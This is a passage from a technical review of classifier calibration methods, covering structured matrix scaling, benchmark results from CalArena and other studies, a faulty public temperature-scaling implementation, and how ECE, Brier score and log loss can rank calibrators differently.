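The general form of the penalty has an adjustable multiplier for each of the three groups of parameters, and adjustable exponents for the group size and for $n$. Berta and colleagues first set all these constants to one, which gives the formula above, and then looked for better values.

They used 65 multi-class data sets from TabRepo, a public store of predictions by classifiers trained on tabular data. They ranked the data sets by how much temperature scaling improved the Brier score, then put every other one into a search group of 33 and kept the other 32 as a control. The search tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 and group-size exponents from −1 to 1. Negative exponents, which penalise larger groups less, as the Dirichlet penalty does, generally did worse than positive ones.

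The best constants from the search beat the starting ones on the 33 search data sets but did about equally well on the 32 control data sets, so Berta and colleagues kept all the constants at one. This also makes their main results, which cover all 65 data sets, more trustworthy, because the constants did not come from a search on 33 of those same data sets. The choice of penalty did depend on the data. They preferred the quadratic penalty to alternatives that set some weights exactly to zero because its results were more stable in early trials.

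### 1,365 tabular experiments

The main comparison had 1,365 experiments, one for each combination of 65 data sets, seven kinds of classifier and three train–test splits. The classifiers were logistic regression, random forests, three kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. TabRepo holds predictions for the default and 200 random settings of each classifier, and Berta and colleagues took the setting with the lowest validation error. They then fitted the calibrators on the same validation predictions they had used to choose the setting.

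These are the average changes from the uncalibrated classifier, where negative numbers are improvements:

| Calibrator | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, no mixing | −0.0024 | −0.0116 |
| Temperature scaling, mixed with uniform | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
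| Dirichlet calibration, default penalty | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

As the number of parameters grew, log loss got worse without a penalty but better with the new one. Structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score nearly twice as much as temperature scaling did, and log loss by 0.006 more. The gain is modest, but it came from one set of constants with no tuning for each data set.

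The result for Dirichlet calibration is weaker evidence against the 2019 method because its penalty was not tuned with the cross-validated search that Kull and colleagues had recommended. Berta and colleagues fixed the penalty at the recommended default because even a single fit was about 70 times slower than structured matrix scaling.

Unpenalised matrix scaling made predictions worse on almost half the data sets. A few very large failures account for most of its average loss of 0.064. The Brier score, which is bounded, rose by only 0.0018.

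To test for significance, Berta and colleagues first averaged the 21 results for each data set, because results from seven classifiers trained on the same data are not independent. They then ranked the calibrators on each data set. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, and a Nemenyi test to compare the calibrators in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. On log loss, only structured matrix scaling ranked significantly better than every other method.

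The same test could not distinguish structured vector scaling from Dirichlet calibration or from unpenalised vector and matrix scaling, partly because it uses ranks, so a calibrator that comes last by 0.01 gets the same rank as one that comes last by 10. Temperature scaling did not differ significantly from no calibration. Its average gain therefore probably came from a minority of data sets, which is plausible for classifiers already tuned on held-out data.

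Berta and colleagues also compared the calibrators' average ranks on the Brier score after dividing the data sets into four groups by calibration set size, and separately into four groups by number of classes. Structured matrix scaling had the best average rank in every group, while the rank of unpenalised matrix scaling varied widely. Because each grouping used only one of these quantities, neither isolates the hardest case, which is many classes with few examples.

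### Networks on CIFAR and ImageNet

The hardest case does appear in the image experiments, which used the network outputs that Kull and colleagues had published. For CIFAR-100, the changes in log loss were:

| CIFAR-100 network | Temperature | Vector, no penalty | Structured vector | Matrix, no penalty | Dirichlet default | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | −0.958 | −0.967 | +28.98 | +1.08 | −0.970 |
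| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.598 | −0.608 | +35.36 | +0.40 | −0.608 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | −0.410 | −0.421 | −0.423 | +37.59 | +1.20 | −0.437 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | −0.851 | −0.864 | +25.52 | +0.54 | −0.869 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 | +8.20 | +0.17 | −0.273 |

The new penalty turned the worst calibrator in the table into the best. Adding a suitable penalty to vector scaling, which has only 200 parameters, made little difference.

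Plain matrix scaling also failed by much more than in 2017, when Guo and colleagues saw the log loss of a ResNet-110 rise from 1.50 to 2.56. The 2017 search probably stopped earlier, while the newer software got closer to the true minimum, where the weights are enormous. A better optimiser therefore gives worse results for a calibrator of this size when it has no penalty.

A penalty tuned for each network did slightly better than the fixed one. On the same ResNet-110, the penalised matrix scaling of 2019 lowered log loss by 0.620, compared with 0.608 for structured matrix scaling. On LeNet-5 it beat temperature scaling by 0.16, compared with 0.14. The 2019 method also used the raw logits and averaged five fitted calibrators, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Structured matrix scaling has the advantage of working without tuning, but there is no sign that it corrects more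 than the 2019 method.

The fixed penalty can also be too strong. On LeNet-5, structured vector scaling improved log loss by 0.219, while unpenalised vector scaling improved it by 0.266. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the penalty multiplies each squared offset by 0.02, so giving every class an offset of about 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.08. This can shrink offsets of that size even when they would improve the predictions. Berta and colleagues had hoped for a model that never does worse than any of the simpler ones, but their structured vector scaling did worse here.

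On ImageNet, where a full matrix would have been too large, Berta and colleagues fitted only temperature and vector scaling. On a DenseNet-161, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.035 and structured vector scaling by 0.037, while unpenalised vector scaling raised it by 0.007. On a ResNet-152, all three lowered it, by 0.047, 0.049 and 0.015 respectively. The $p/(2n)$ rule predicts this overfitting well. If the calibration set had 25,000 images, as in 2017, fitting the 1,999 free parameters of vector scaling should add 0.040 to the log loss. The measured gaps between the penalised and unpenalised versions were 0.044 and 0.034.

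### Why LeNet gains so much more than ResNet

Temperature scaling achieved 99% of the improvement that structured matrix scaling made on ResNet-110, but only 49% on LeNet-5. The paper does not explain the difference. No calibrator can lower refinement error, so a more complex one can improve on temperature scaling by at most the remaining calibration error.

A deep ResNet's miscalibration is mostly general overconfidence, which a single temperature can largely correct. LeNet-5 misclassifies about two thirds of the CIFAR-100 test images, and overconfidence is a smaller part of its problem.

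In the table, unpenalised vector scaling achieved 0.266 of the 0.273 improvement on LeNet-5, so almost all of the correction came from a separate multiplier and offset for each class. The network had consistently given some classes too much probability and others too little. A network's last layer normally has its own offset for each class, and training that reached its minimum would have balanced these on the training images. Such a large gain from rebalancing the classes suggests that the LeNet's training stopped before reaching that minimum, although the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

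If so, the LeNet-5 result is weak evidence about well-trained networks. Structured matrix scaling beat temperature scaling by 0.006 to 0.027 in log loss on the other four CIFAR-100 networks, and by 0.002 to 0.010 on the four corresponding CIFAR-10 networks. Each result comes from a single split of the data, but the direction is the same in all eight.

### Two classes

With two classes, the quadratic correction $az^2 + bz + c$ has only three parameters, so Berta and colleagues fitted it without a penalty. It had the best log loss and Brier score over 2,184 experiments on tabular data. It reduced the Brier score by 0.0034, compared with 0.0026 for Platt scaling fitted to the logits, 0.0025 for isotonic regression and 0.0018 for temperature scaling. Platt and temperature scaling were statistically tied on log loss.

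Unlike Platt scaling, a quadratic can give two different logits the same probability. In the earlier example with $a = 0.375$ and $b = 1.25$, the corrected log-odds fall until the logit reaches −1.67 and then rise, so logits of −4 and 0.67 receive the same probability. This is harmless if inputs with those two logits are equally likely to be positive, as they were in the example. But if the curve came from noise in a small calibration set, the calibrator gives the same probability to inputs that the classifier had correctly separated, and refinement error rises.

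The researchers' software package, *Probmetrics*, uses quadratic scaling by default for two classes and structured matrix scaling for three or more. According to its documentation, Platt scaling (listed there as affine scaling) does worse in their benchmarks but preserves the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Engineers who mainly need to rank cases therefore have reason to prefer Platt scaling. The documentation also describes temperature scaling as the method with the least risk of overfitting.

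### The faulty baseline

Berta and colleagues ran three implementations of temperature scaling. One of them, the public code for the 2017 paper (gpleiss, 2017, *Temperature Scaling*), raised average log loss by 0.0278 on the 1,365 multi-class experiments and by 0.0043 on the 2,184 two-class experiments. On the two-class experiments, a properly fitted temperature lowered log loss by 0.0142.

The cause was that the search for the temperature did not always converge. Log loss is convex in $1/T$, but Berta and colleagues found in their early-stopping paper that most existing implementations search over $T$ itself. As a function of $T$, the loss still has a single minimum, but at high temperatures it flattens out towards $\log K$ and is no longer convex, which can mislead a method that uses curvature to choose its steps. The step size sometimes caused trouble as well. The slope with respect to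 $1/T$ always increases, so their own version finds where it crosses zero by halving an interval 30 times, which is faster and more reliable.

Users had noticed the problem years earlier. In March 2022, *ECE Increasing* (austinmw, 2022) described a small network for recognising handwritten digits whose log loss rose from 0.645 to 0.779 at the supposedly optimal temperature of 1.229. A temperature of 1 leaves the network unchanged, so a search that converges cannot raise the loss on the data it was fitted to. A reply in 2023 recommended a higher learning rate or more iterations. An index of the code shows no change between August 2021 and April 2025, so the repair came later. Berta and colleagues had reported the fault to the code's owners.

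By April 2025 the code had 1,135 stars and 163 forks on GitHub, and other libraries had built on it. PyHealth, for example, describes its temperature scaling as based on this implementation, though that does not prove that it inherited the fault.

The 2017 results are probably sound. Guo and colleagues reported finding the temperature with a different optimiser, conjugate gradient, in an older software framework. Also, an unconverged search can only make temperature scaling look worse than it is, and they still found it the best method on most tasks.

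The faulty temperature search may have affected later claims to have beaten temperature scaling. It raised log loss by about 0.04 in the multi-class experiments, more than six times the 0.006 by which structured matrix scaling beat a well-fitted temperature. A new calibrator with no real advantage could therefore have looked clearly better than the faulty baseline. The risk is greatest in studies that report only ECE, because a properly fitted temperature can also raise ECE, so a high ECE does not show that the search failed.

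Readers can sometimes use published numbers to check whether a baseline was weak. In the 2019 experiments on ResNet-110, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.149 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.602 on CIFAR-100. The 2026 implementation gives the same two figures on the same network outputs, so the gains that Kull and colleagues reported for matrix scaling on those networks did not come from a weak baseline. Readers can't run this check when a study publishes neither log loss nor network outputs. In the introduction to *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues say that two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same calibrator because of missing and outdated implementations, small test collections and inconsistent measures.

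## What large benchmarks find

In *CalArena* (May 2026), Berta and colleagues tried to remove those causes of disagreement. They collected 19 calibrators for two-class problems and 19 for problems with more than two classes in one software package, and ran them on stored predictions from 1,791 experiments, each pairing one trained classifier with one data set.

| Benchmark | Classifiers | Data sets | Experiments |
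|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Image models, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Older tabular models, more classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Newer tabular models, more classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Image models, more classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The older tabular predictions come from TabRepo, the repository used in the structured matrix scaling experiments, and the newer ones come from TabArena, a public leaderboard. Berta and colleagues took 11 of TabArena's highest-rated single models, eight of which are networks pretrained on many other tables. The image models range from LeNet to recent vision transformers. Only 41 of the experiments involve images, so the evidence about image networks is much more limited than the total number of experiments suggests.

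### How the comparison works

The tabular stores contain no logits, so the calibrators use only the classifier's probabilities, and methods designed for logits use the logarithms of those probabilities instead. With these inputs, matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling share one formula and differ mainly in their penalties, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what a penalty does.

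Fitting to probabilities instead of logits seems to do little harm. Berta and colleagues fitted temperature, vector and matrix scaling both ways for the image models, which do have logits. On the six smaller image data sets they could not distinguish the differences from noise, and on ImageNet vector scaling did much worse with the raw logits. Adding the same offset to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of (4, 2, 1) and (14, 12, 11) give the same ones. But if vector scaling multiplies the second logit by 1.1, the gap between the top two classes becomes 1.8 for the first set and 0.8 for the second. With 1,000 classes, vector scaling apparently fits noise in the offset.

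Berta and colleagues ran every method at fixed settings and measured how much it lowered the Brier score on test data. They preferred the Brier score to log loss because log loss can be infinite. They ranked the methods by win rate, the share of competitors (including the uncalibrated classifier) that a method beats on an experiment, averaged over the experiments in a benchmark. With 20 entrants, a calibrator that beats 15 of the other 19 has a win rate of 0.79 on that experiment.

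Adding a poor calibrator to a comparison raises the others' win rates, because the average win rate is always one half, apart from ties. A win by 0.00001 also counts as much as a win by 0.1. For the overall rankings, Berta and colleagues averaged three benchmarks with equal weight, so the 13 two-class image experiments have as much influence as the 832 older tabular ones.

### Two classes

The table gives the average fall in Brier score, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means that the calibrator made the predictions worse.

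| Calibrator | Older tabular | Newer tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Spline | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
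| Histogram binning, equal-count bins | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

Beta calibration, a 2017 method by Kull and two co-authors, turns a probability $p$ into $\sigma(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c)$. If $a = b$, this is Platt scaling on the logit. If they differ, it can correct probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, for example, it lowers 0.99 to 0.91 but leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. The spline method fits a smooth curve with a penalty on bending. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case added as a negative example and once as a positive one. It then combines the two resulting probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$, into $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, so 0.70 and 0.76 become 0.72.

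On the older tabular models, hardly any method beat the uncalibrated classifier. The best method won about 60% of its comparisons and the uncalibrated classifier about 50%. The differences were clearer on the newer tabular models, where quadratic scaling, beta calibration and the spline each won more than 70% of their comparisons and the uncalibrated classifier won fewer than half. On images, the uncalibrated classifier won less than 20%. Averaged over the three benchmarks, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration had the highest win rates, followed by the spline.

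Adding Platt scaling's offset to temperature scaling helped more than adding a third parameter. The offset raised the gain by 0.06, 0.11 and 0.58 on the three benchmarks. Quadratic scaling, which adds the third parameter, raised it by another 0.06 on the older tabular models, did not change it on the newer ones, and lowered it by 0.18 on images.

Platt scaling performed much worse when applied to probabilities, as in scikit-learn's implementation. No choice of $a$ and $b$ in the formula $\sigma(ap + b)$ leaves a well-calibrated classifier unchanged. With $a = 6$ and $b = -3$, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but 0.001 becomes 0.05. An engineer who finds that Platt scaling hurts may have tried only this version.

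The 95% intervals around the tabular gains are about ±0.4 for the older models and up to ±0.5 for the newer ones, so none of those gains differs clearly from zero. The intervals mostly reflect that some data sets have more miscalibration to correct than others. That variation affects all the calibrators alike, so two methods with overlapping intervals may still differ reliably when compared on the same data sets. The win rates are based on that comparison, but they don't measure the size of the differences.

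### More than two classes

For more classes, the next table adds the change in accuracy in percentage points, in brackets. One-versus-rest methods have the label OvR.

| Calibrator | Images | Older tabular | Newer tabular | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix | 5.17 (+0.83) | 0.63 (+0.16) | 0.02 (+0.07) | – |
| Vector, no penalty | 4.83 (+0.62) | 0.50 (+0.12) | 0.00 (+0.10) | 0.00 (−0.11) |
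| Structured vector | 4.80 (+0.54) | 0.52 (+0.01) | 0.02 (+0.07) | 0.33 (0.00) |
| Platt on logits, OvR | 4.52 (+0.40) | 0.50 (+0.09) | 0.00 (+0.07) | 0.11 (−0.23) |
| Spline, OvR | 4.39 (+0.35) | 0.52 (+0.21) | 0.03 (+0.02) | – |
| Temperature | 4.09 (0) | 0.41 (0) | −0.02 (0) | 0.32 (0) |
| Ensemble temperature | 4.06 (0) | 0.42 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.42 (0) |
| CatBoost | 3.62 (+0.37) | 0.65 (+0.30) | −0.14 (−0.22) | – |
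| Dirichlet, default penalty | 0.06 (−1.33) | 0.36 (−0.07) | −0.01 (+0.03) | – |
| Matrix, no penalty | −10.12 (−4.39) | −0.04 (−0.17) | −0.06 (−0.01) | – |

The three full-matrix methods gave very different results on images. Without a penalty, the full matrix raised the Brier score by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. With the default Dirichlet penalty, the average gain was about zero. Structured matrix scaling had the largest average gain of any method and a win rate close to 0.95, but a single temperature still achieved 79% of that gain.

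Temperature scaling cannot match the 0.83-point increase in accuracy from structured matrix scaling. Weak networks probably account for a good part of that increase. In 2019, penalised matrix scaling lowered the error rate of a LeNet on CIFAR-100 by 4 points, and one such gain among 20 experiments would add 0.2 points to the average.

The damage from unpenalised matrix scaling also varied a lot. A few collapses dominate the average of −10.12, so its interval of ±10.41 just includes zero. On tabular data, where most problems have few classes, the method did almost no harm on average.

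On the newer tabular models, no calibrator's improvement in Brier score was distinguishable from zero, and temperature scaling made the predictions very slightly worse. Berta and colleagues had chosen each classifier's settings by log loss on the validation data, which already favours well-calibrated models. Flexible calibrators could still make predictions worse, as CatBoost did when it raised the Brier score by 0.14 ± 0.11. The best method lowered it by only 0.03.

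### A thousand classes

On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues left out the full-matrix methods because they were too slow. Ensemble temperature scaling, the three-parameter mix, had a win rate of almost 1. It beat plain temperature scaling by 0.10 there and on six of the seven benchmarks overall, never by more than 0.11. Unpenalised vector scaling has 2,000 parameters, and noise cancelled whatever it gained by treating classes separately. Structured vector scaling scored within 0.01 of plain temperature scaling.

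One-versus-rest methods did badly here, and histogram binning with equal-count bins lowered accuracy by 74 points. Berta and colleagues used ten bins per class, so each class's top bin holds a tenth of all the images. Only about one image in 1,000 shows a given class, so even if all of those images fall into the top bin, the observed rate there is at most about 1%. An average image is in the top bin for 100 classes at once. The calibrator gives these classes similar probabilities, whether the classifier had given them 0.9 or 0.001, so the prediction becomes close to a random pick among them.

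One-versus-rest methods are competitive when there are few classes. On the older tabular data sets with three classes, the one-versus-rest spline beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. Structured matrix scaling came out ahead as Berta and colleagues added data sets with four, five and six classes.

Berta and colleagues also conclude that smooth corrections beat stepwise ones. Their best example is centred isotonic regression, which joins the centres of the isotonic steps with straight lines and so keeps apart outputs that ordinary isotonic regression merges. It had a larger average Brier gain than the ordinary version on five of the seven benchmarks. The ordinary version had the larger gain on the two smaller image benchmarks, 3.02 against 2.60 on the one with two classes and 4.16 against 4.08 on the one with more than two.

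### Boosted trees as calibrators

Recalibration is a small classification problem, with the original probabilities as inputs and the true class as the answer, so any standard classifier can serve as the calibrator. Berta and colleagues tried three libraries for boosted trees, CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They limited the trees to a depth of three, trained five models by cross-validation and stopped each one when its loss on the left-out fold stopped improving. They call this early stopping an arguably unfair advantage, since the other methods got no such tuning.

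Other methods mostly beat the tree models. On the older two-class tabular models, CatBoost gained 0.30, LightGBM 0.16 and XGBoost 0.06, compared with 0.36 for three-parameter quadratic scaling. On the newer multi-class models, all three made the predictions worse. CatBoost had the largest average gain on the older multi-class data, 0.65, but by win rate it was practically tied with four other methods, behind the two structured ones, so a few data sets evidently account for much of its average.

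In a separate test on the older two-class models, Berta and colleagues made two changes to a standard CatBoost model with 100 trees. Limiting tree depth to three improved the win rate, as did preventing the corrected probability from falling as the original rises, and combining the two worked best. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so it is less able than a deeper tree to isolate a few odd calibration examples. The second change rules out reversals in the ranking, which are usually noise in a two-class problem. Even with both changes, the corrected probability moves in steps because a sum of trees is piecewise constant.

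Boosted trees are more common in work on multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. The calibrator takes both the probability and group membership as inputs, which trees handle well. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses a LightGBM calibrator with trees of depth two and stops training after 50 rounds without improvement. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that without early stopping such calibrators eventually fit the noise. The best stopping point comes at a nearly fixed total, roughly the number of rounds times the step size. It comes later as the sample grows, just as the structured penalty loosens.

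Trees are also poor at multiplying logits by a constant, which temperature scaling does exactly. A tree needs many splits to approximate this, and boosting libraries shrink each tree's contribution to avoid overfitting, which leaves the sum slightly too small. *MCGrad* (2025), a LightGBM method designed for very large web services, therefore rescales all the logits by one fitted factor after every round of boosting.

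### Reasons to discount the ranking

Berta and colleagues invented both top-ranked methods, quadratic scaling for two classes and structured matrix scaling for more than two. In their paper on structured scaling, they chose the form of the penalty after trials on some of the older multi-class data sets that *CalArena* reuses, and they tested the method on many of the same image networks. The newer tabular models are a cleaner test, and on those structured matrix scaling gained 0.02 ± 0.04. All the predictions and code are public, so others can check the ranking.

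The fixed settings in *CalArena* put some methods at a disadvantage. Dirichlet calibration again ran with its default penalty instead of a tuned one, so its 0.06 on images is weak evidence of how the method performs when used as Kull and colleagues recommended. The comparison also omits the order-preserving networks of Rahimi and colleagues, which were too slow to run. Only two of the multi-class calibrators, temperature scaling and the three-part mix, always keep the predicted class, so *CalArena* does not show whether a flexible calibrator that always keeps it would beat a matrix.

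The intervals for the image models are probably too narrow. Berta and colleagues calculated them as if the 20 multi-class experiments were independent, but these cover only six data sets, and networks trained on the same images tend to need similar corrections. The benchmark includes no language models or text classifiers. Berta and colleagues note that next-word prediction has so many classes that only a few methods could run.

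### An independent benchmark

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested calibrators on the same 30 two-class TabArena tasks a few months earlier. They trained 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to pretrained tabular networks, with five-fold cross-validation. They compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers and Pearsonify, a recent package that puts intervals around probabilities. They did not include temperature scaling or any multi-class method, so the study is relevant to the dispute only for two-class problems.

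Venn–Abers lowered the Brier score by 4.1% on average, beta calibration by 3.9% and isotonic regression by 3.7%. Each helped in only slightly more than half of the runs (54%, 58% and 53%), which suggests that a minority of badly calibrated classifiers produced most of the average gain. The largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008%. Venn–Abers and beta calibration improved log loss by far the most, while Platt scaling improved it in just half the runs. Venn–Abers has an advantage on log loss partly because its formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whereas isotonic regression can. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests.

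Beta calibration did well in both benchmarks, but Venn–Abers did well in only one. *CalArena* ranks Venn–Abers ninth of 20 on the newer two-class tabular models, with a Brier gain of 0.16 against 0.25 for beta calibration. The benchmarks may differ because they used different classifiers. Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged over weak classifiers such as naive Bayes, whose probabilities need large corrections, whereas Berta and colleagues used only the strongest models from the leaderboard.

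Recalibration made several of the best models worse. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, broke down the same runs for three boosted-tree classifiers after Venn–Abers calibration:

| Classifier | Runs with significant miscalibration before | Change in Brier score | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 40% | +2.2% | 18% |
| LightGBM | 81% | −1.5% | 43% |
| XGBoost | 97% | −5.0% | 67% |

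Manokhin attributes CatBoost's loss to noise from the calibrator, but the calibrated classifier also learned from fewer examples, because Manokhin and Grønhaug held back part of the training data for calibration. They acknowledge this difference, and their study cannot separate the two effects. *CalArena* uses the same frozen classifier before and after calibration, and on these 30 tasks Venn–Abers and beta calibration both improved the average Brier score of some very strong models. Some of the harm that Manokhin reports therefore probably came from the lost training data. That harm matters to an engineer who has to give up training examples, but it is weak evidence about how many parameters a calibrator should have.

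Manokhin also says that, of the five calibrators, temperature scaling did the least harm to models that were already well calibrated. This claim carries little weight, because the January paper on these runs lists Pearsonify where the later paper lists temperature scaling, and it gives no results for temperature scaling.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a much smaller study, compares temperature scaling with two other calibrators on a single data set about telephone customers who cancel their contracts, using five classifiers and 15 random seeds. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five classifiers. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, which make mistakes on the rare class count for more. The paper attributes this to the ensembles' predictions being bunched in two groups.

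Temperature scaling's lack of an offset is probably part of the reason too. Counting each positive example three times in training raises the log-odds by about $\log 3$, or 1.1, and temperature scaling can't subtract a constant. Platt scaling, which has an offset, halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models but made an already well-calibrated one slightly worse.

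## How the choice of measure changes the winner

Berta and colleagues ranked the calibrators in *CalArena* by Brier score, but they also published log loss, ECE and accuracy for the same runs. On the 832 older two-class tabular experiments, each measure has a different winner. Quadratic scaling comes first by Brier score, histogram binning with equal-count bins by ECE, and Platt scaling on probabilities by accuracy. The CDF spline comes first by log loss. It fits a smooth curve to the running count of positives and uses the curve's slope as the corrected probability. The table gives average improvements, multiplied by 100, with the rank among 20 entrants in brackets.

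| Calibrator | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 (1) | 1.27 (6) | 0.92 (13) |
| CDF spline | 0.30 (7) | 1.78 (1) | 0.85 (14) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 (11) | 1.26 (7) | 0.67 (18) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 (12) | −16.22 (20) | 1.81 (5) |
| Platt scaling, then binning | −0.32 (19) | 0.65 (14) | 2.26 (3) |
| Histogram binning, equal-count bins | −0.44 (20) | −12.52 (18) | 2.44 (1) |

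On the newer two-class tabular models, histogram binning with equal-count bins ranks third by ECE but again ranks last by Brier score. The same five methods, all of which produce step functions, take the top five places by ECE on both benchmarks, but none ranks higher than tenth by Brier score on either.

### Why step functions do well on ECE

ECE compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies and ignores refinement, so it does not penalize a calibrator for merging distinct outputs. Merging can even lower the measured error. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of each of 1,000 yes/no cases, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and another always says 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, so any measured ECE is due to chance. With 15 bins, the average ECE is about 3.8 points for the first forecaster and 1.3 for the second. The first forecaster's cases fill all 15 bins, each with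 its own chance gap between stated probability and observed frequency, and ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, so they cannot cancel. The two-class Brier score ranks the forecasters correctly, at 0.17 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Histogram binning with ten bins produces at most ten different probabilities, so it benefits from the same effect.

On ImageNet, histogram binning with equal-count bins lowered top-class ECE by 2.84 points, but accuracy fell by 73.73 points. The method spread the probability over about a hundred classes, so confidence and accuracy were both very low and the gap between them, which ECE measures, was small. The Brier score rose by 0.65.

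A calibrator also tends to do best on the measure that shares its design. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, compared two kinds of histogram binning on ImageNet, one with a single set of bins for all the classes and one with separate bins for each class:

| Measure | Uncalibrated | Shared bins | Separate bins for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 6.7% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
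| ECE computed class by class | 22.4% | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Shared bins remove most of the error measured by ordinary ECE, while separate bins increase it. Separate bins are the better choice when ECE is computed class by class.

### One zero can ruin log loss

Isotonic regression improves the average Brier score on both two-class tabular benchmarks, but on the older one it raises log loss by 0.16, the worst result of any method. Suppose one in 200 of the inputs with the lowest outputs is positive. If the lowest step of the isotonic fit covers 100 calibration examples, there is a 61% chance that none of them is positive, and the calibrator then gives all such inputs a probability of exactly zero. Forecasting 0 instead of the ideal 0.005 raises the expected Brier score by 0.005², or 0.000025, but makes the expected log loss infinite, because one in 200 of these inputs is positive.

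The average log losses that Berta and colleagues published are finite, so their software evidently replaces predicted probabilities of zero with a tiny positive number. A positive case predicted at zero then has a log loss of 34.5 if that number is $10^{-15}$ and 16.1 if it is $10^{-7}$. With $10^{-15}$, one such case in 200 adds 0.17 to the average log loss, about as much as isotonic regression added in the benchmark.

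Centred isotonic regression smooths the steps but can still output zero, and it raised log loss by 0.16, as much as standard isotonic regression did. Venn–Abers, a version of isotonic regression that avoids exact zeros, lowered log loss by 0.016. A few extreme outputs therefore cause most of isotonic regression's poor result. Whether they matter depends on how the probabilities are used. An insurer who sets prices from them could lose a great deal from a forecast of exactly zero, but a doctor who only checks whether a risk exceeds 10% would make the same decision at 0 as at 0.005.

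### How bins and test-set size affect ECE

An ECE estimate has two errors that push in opposite directions. One comes from binning, which hides miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. In an example from Nixon and colleagues, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and it gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58 and gets them all right. All the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. The true average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.465. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited test data, binning never overstates the true error. For an ImageNet network corrected by Platt scaling, the estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

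With limited test data, chance inflates the estimated calibration error. For the squared error, each bin with a true rate of $q$ adds about $q(1-q)/n_{\text{test}}$ on average, where $n_{\text{test}}$ is the number of test examples, so $B$ bins add at most about $B/(4n_{\text{test}})$. With 100 bins and 1,000 test examples, a perfectly calibrated classifier could appear to have a root-mean-square error of 0.16. Kumar and colleagues recommend subtracting an estimate of this excess, a correction that meteorologists had developed earlier. They proved that the corrected estimate needs test examples in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$. The correction cannot recover miscalibration that averages out within bins.

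Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View…*, showed that computing binned ECE amounts to fitting a calibrator to the test set. The fitted function has one line segment per bin, each with a slope of 1 and a height chosen by least squares, and ECE is the average distance between this function and the predicted probabilities. The number of bins is therefore the number of fitted parameters. Too few bins underfit the true correction and too many overfit the test labels, the same trade-off engineers face when choosing a calibrator. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation on the test set.

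The choice of calibration measure can change which recalibration method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods on a single CIFAR-10 network using 32 variants of ECE, built from five two-way choices such as equal-width or equal-count bins and top class or all classes. Every method except vector and matrix scaling came first under at least one variant. Temperature scaling was first under ordinary ECE but fifth when equal-count bins replaced equal-width bins. The rankings also changed with the number of bins. When it varied from 10 to 50, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-count bins, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the comparison used one network and several methods were nearly tied.

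*h-calibration* (2025) compares about twenty calibrators. In its tests, histogram binning reduced calibration error by 20% under one version of ECE and increased it by 14% under another. Temperature scaling had lower error than vector and matrix scaling under both versions.

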